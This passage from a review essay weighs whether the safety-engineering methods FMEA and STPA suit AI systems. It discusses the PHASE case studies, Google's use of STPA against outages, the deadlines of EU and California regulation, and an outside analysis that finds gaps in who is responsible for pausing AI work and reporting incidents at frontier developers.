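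None of these comparisons included unstructured brainstorming, which many ML practitioners use now, and there seems to be no published experiment comparing it with FMEA and STPA. Such an experiment is feasible, since *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) compared teams that brainstormed the risks of AI systems with and without help from simulated stakeholders. Teams with help listed 21.1 risks on average, and teams without it listed 15.6. Both averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the extra risks were all indirect, which people find harder to imagine. If brainstorming can improve this much without any safety engineering, a fair test of STPA should compare it with both unstructured and assisted brainstorming.

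A test would also need a better measure than the number of entries. Rismani and colleagues note that a list of possible failures is hard to validate because the failures have not happened yet. Waiting for them to happen would only partly help, because a company that heeds a warning may prevent the harm and make the warning look like a false alarm. Researchers could instead give the analysts a system whose later problems are known to the researchers but not to the analysts, and count how many the analysts foresee. They could also ask independent experts to rate the entries without telling them which method produced each one.

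*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies with no structured method try STPA on a single threat, with one or two analysts, to learn what resources it requires and what it offers. A company could turn this trial into the second kind of test by giving two other employees the same documents and the same number of hours to brainstorm harms, then comparing the two lists.

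## Whether the methods fit general-purpose models and the companies that build them

An AI company might struggle to use FMEA or STPA even if a fair trial showed that the method finds harms that brainstorming misses. Engineers mostly apply the two methods to products with a known purpose, in industries with a long tradition of safety work. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the practitioners Rismani interviewed doubted that their companies had the culture or the staff to use the methods.

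### Models with no fixed use

An engineer who analyses a car's brakes knows that a driver will use them on a road. The invented bank knows almost as much about how its scoring model will be used. But a company that releases a large language model doesn't know whether the next user wants a recipe or advice about chest pain. An FMEA analyst can't give a wrong answer one severity rating when the harm could range from a bad meal to a death. If the analyst uses STPA instead, they can't include the people who act on the answer in the control diagram without knowing who those people are.

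Analysts normally use FMEA and STPA when they know where a system will operate and who will use it, and their results may not hold for other settings or users. Practitioners raised this problem for both text-to-image and language models. Rismani and colleagues largely agree, and they leave general-purpose models to further research.

Practitioners said the model itself was hard to divide up for FMEA, and STPA has the same problem. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, point out that analysts can't easily isolate the reasoning behind a single control action in a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), so they divided a delivery drone's flight instead. They split it into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and planned separate tests for each, with disturbances such as wind and faulty sensors. A chatbot has no single mission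 that could be divided into phases like this.

The most direct reply is PHASE, the adaptation of STPA that Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon published in 2024 and revised in 2026. *From Silos to Systems* bases PHASE on three cases. In the first, a Dutch hospital is developing a simple statistical model to warn doctors that a premature baby may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the second, researchers in Canada are developing a reinforcement learning program to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. In the third, a filmmaker uses text-to-image tools for storyboards. Only the third case involves a general-purpose model, and it reuses the workshops and interviews from the 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues, so it adds little new evidence.

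In PHASE, analysts draw system boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, not the model itself. Developers choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns. In the image case, the analysts found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary because they couldn't tell whether anyone inside it could control a given hazard. They drew the boundary around making and sharing one storyboard instead. Within that boundary, someone can stop a false or harmful image from spreading by changing the prompt, adjusting a filter or deciding not to publish.

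This answers part of the objection, because a company can analyse its data preparation once and the results will apply to every use of the model. But the storyboard analysis works because the analysts chose a use, which supplied the missing context. The company still has to decide which of thousands of uses to analyse, and PHASE gives little help with that. A business that builds a product on someone else's model knows its own users better but has less control over the model.

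PHASE also lets analysts move a component within the control structure. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alert, it is feedback, and the analysts draw the alert system below the doctors. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alert, the system goes above them. This is useful for general-purpose assistants, because one employer may let staff consult the assistant while another expects them to obey it. The same could happen at the bank, where the clerk can override a score. If managers question every override, the scoring system in effect controls the clerk.

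PHASE also adds a class of loss scenarios in which a model's capabilities change after the analysis, through retraining, updates or new uses, and the safeguards don't keep up. Analysts are already supposed to repeat STPA over a system's life, so the new scenarios mainly give them a reason to do so when the model changes, but analysts can't use them to predict which new capabilities it will have.

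The sepsis case shows why testing the model alone isn't enough. The loss is the death or injury of a baby, and one hazard is a late diagnosis. Ordering a blood test is a control action, and failing to order one when the baby is ill is unsafe. In one loss scenario, the system raises no alarm and the doctor takes this as a sign of low risk. In another, the system has raised so many false alarms that the doctor ignores a real one. The model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to either, because the test doesn't include the doctor.

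The analysts also found a hazard in the training data. Some entries in a baby's medical record may exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion. It would do well on test data with similar entries but be much less useful as an early warning.

The hospital runs the model in the background and clinicians don't yet use its output, so nobody knows how often these problems would occur. Experienced staff could probably have predicted the false-alarm problem without drawing a diagram. The alert also has only one purpose, so the case is better evidence for examining more than the model itself than for using STPA on general-purpose systems.

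### Social relations in a control diagram

A control structure consists of commands and feedback, and many relationships involve neither. An ethicist in the interviews objected that analysts end up "choosing proxies for social phenomena and they're going to be insufficient". The bank's diagram has an arrow for the clerk's power to override a score but none for the clerk's fear of looking soft in front of colleagues, which may determine whether the clerk ever uses that power. An analyst could add the colleagues, but they don't direct the clerk, so an arrow marked "control" would be misleading.

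*From Silos to Systems* concedes that control and feedback don't capture the nuances of joint decisions or social influence. It also accepts that analysts' values affect the results, and that analysts can leave out the social elements altogether.

The paper's own case studies leave out some of the people involved and some of what they can do. The analysts expected nurses and parents to be involved with the sepsis alert, but left them out of the diagram to keep it simple. In the insulin case, they listed quality of life, including the patient's autonomy, among the possible losses, but in the diagram of the working device, the patient only supplies glucose readings and receives insulin. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions in that diagram. All were linked to doses that were too large or too small, and none directly involved a social or ethical risk. The analysts might have found one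 that did if the diagram had included a way for the patient to refuse a dose.

A supporter could reply that the diagram makes these omissions easier to see. A nurse looking at it will notice that it has no nurses, which is harder to notice in the notes of a conversation. PHASE suggests that several analysts, chosen for their differences, do the work and compare their lists. It also calls for an industry standard for what a good analysis looks like.

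This is a fair reply if the alternative is unstructured brainstorming. But the nurse can point out the missing relationship only if someone shows them the diagram, and comparing lists helps only if one of the analysts thought of it. Rismani led all three analyses, so they don't show how much a second analyst's results would differ. The ethicist who complained about proxies wanted STPA's users to understand its limits, but didn't reject the method.

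### Whether the system should exist

Suppose a company sells software that guesses people's gender from photographs. In an FMEA, the function would be to guess correctly, a wrong guess would be a failure mode, and the recommended action might be to collect more varied photographs. The software would then make fewer mistakes, but anyone who thinks software shouldn't assign genders to people at all would object just as strongly to the improved version.

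Rismani and colleagues use gender classification to illustrate the limits of both methods. They argue that FMEA or STPA could make such a system only marginally safer, and that neither is adequate for determining whether a technology is good for society.

STPA's broad definition of a loss does not solve this problem. Analysts could count it as a loss when software defines people's gender for them, and the hazard would then be that the software assigns someone a gender. But one of Leveson and Thomas's criteria for a hazard, as Senczyszyn and colleagues summarise them, excludes any state that the system must normally be in to achieve its goals, and assigning genders is the whole purpose of this software. An analyst who follows the rule has to drop the hazard or narrow it, perhaps to photographs used without consent, and the analysis then omits the objection to the product itself.

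One answer is that this decision belongs to someone else. Nobody expects an analysis of a car's brakes to settle whether a city should have cars. That is reasonable as long as someone does make the decision before the engineers start improving the product. Otherwise, a long and careful hazard analysis could be mistaken for approval, especially in a company where product teams are eager to launch.

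Rismani and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are "necessary but not enough". The gender example is good evidence that they are not enough, but the case that they are necessary is weaker. The interviews revealed disjointed practices and no systematic process, which suggests that companies need one, but it doesn't have to be FMEA or STPA.

### Incentives, skills and time

Many of the practitioners said that the industry's culture and companies' lack of capacity would hinder adoption. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". If engineers did the analyses themselves, the company would also have to change what it rewards them for.

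Participants expected STPA to be harder to introduce than the more familiar FMEA. A research scientist said colleagues tend to look for a single line of causes and try to break it at one point. A programme manager expected STPA to require more coordination between teams. Participants said they would explore it only if they saw concrete evidence of its benefits.

Some of the eight people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed had seen such attempts. One had developed a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. A consultant's client struggled to train and support staff in STPA. Another participant said the work never ends, because by the time a team finishes reviewing a system, it has to start again. A lecturer who taught fault tree analysis saw no sign that students used it later.

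According to these interviews, formal methods are used mainly by teams in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. It is unclear whether more regulation would help. Martelaro and colleagues repeat a concern from a 2020 manifesto by the safety researcher Andrew Rae and others that professionals in regulated industries appear to do hazard analysis largely because the rules require it, and that there is little research on how they use it or whether it helps. Accidents in such industries have fallen, but Rismani and colleagues note that makers of cars and medical devices adopted safety engineering alongside changes in regulation and in their own organisations, so it is hard to tell how much the analyses contributed.

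Google's experience is the best evidence on the other side. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use STPA to prevent outages. Falzone and Sloss (2024) report in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX, that each analysis takes a matter of engineer-weeks. They say the analyses have revealed hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage.

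They illustrate the method with a real outage. A program at Google reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was much too low, and it calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage. A control structure includes both a program's calculations and the information it receives, but engineers had paid less attention to the information.

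Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes another case, in which engineers analyzed a planned program for adding road closures to Google Maps. The program would compare each new list of closures with the previous one and add whatever had changed. Klein's analysis showed that if the program failed to add a closure, the next two lists would both contain it, so the program would find no change and never add it. Google Maps could then send drivers into a parade. Reviewers had already approved the design. Five engineers needed only about 27 hours of combined work to find seven flaws and correct them, because nobody had built the program yet.

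This suggests that lack of time need not rule out STPA, at least in a shortened form. Klein says that Google's teams usually complete about 20% of an analysis, often because they have found so much by then. They also consider the cost of a fix when deciding what to do first. Snover says that the original approach, in which engineers must solve every problem, suits nuclear plants but "doesn't really work for our world".

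*Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* (Holthaus) reports that skills in STPA have been harder to spread. Google began its training in 2021 with a class of 40. Staff who heard about the Mars Polar Lander found the story interesting but couldn't see how it applied to software. A later three-day workshop filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most who came never tried STPA on their own systems. Google now offers shorter tutorials, and its staff were still teaching STPA in March 2026, when Thomas, Klein and Holthaus ran a session at a workshop on STAMP (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

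All these accounts come from people who promote STPA at Google, and none compares STPA with an ordinary design review of the same length. Google's managers also have good reason to prevent outages, which hurt the company immediately, whereas the bank loses only a little interest when it refuses someone who could have repaid. Google's experience shows that engineers at a large AI company can learn STPA and find it useful, but not that a company would use it to protect people whose losses have little effect on it.

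The law could supply that incentive, but neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 required FMEA or STPA in December 2026. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so these requirements would cover the bank's model. They include a risk management process but don't prescribe either method.

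SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers "systemic" risks. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) say in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that no established risk-management standard exists for general-purpose AI. A company can therefore choose its own method. It could meet a duty to assess catastrophic risk without considering harms like unfair loan refusals.

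### Frontier developers' published frameworks

Outsiders can apply some of these methods without a company's cooperation. In a June 2026 workshop paper, Carlucci and colleagues used the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with other public documents and laws, to describe a generic developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They made a general-purpose model manageable by choosing one use, as PHASE did with the storyboard.

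They then applied STECA, a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a plan, and looked for who performs each control action and what feedback they receive. For four control actions, the public record named no responsible party:

- maintaining the policy on access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work;
- reporting incidents.

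Carlucci and colleagues expected outsiders to be able to check who is responsible for the risk assessments and summaries, because these correspond to legal duties. They don't claim that nobody does this work, since companies may have assigned it internally without saying so.

They considered FMEA but set it aside without testing it. FMEA lists the failures of individual components, so they judged it less suited to risks that arise from interactions. An FMEA of the company's procedures could have included "pause the model" as a step, but the analysts could have completed it without recording who gives the order.

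Carlucci and colleagues caution that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. The four gaps are easier to check than most such findings because another team can search the same documents for a responsible person or group, though that team might disagree about which control actions need one.
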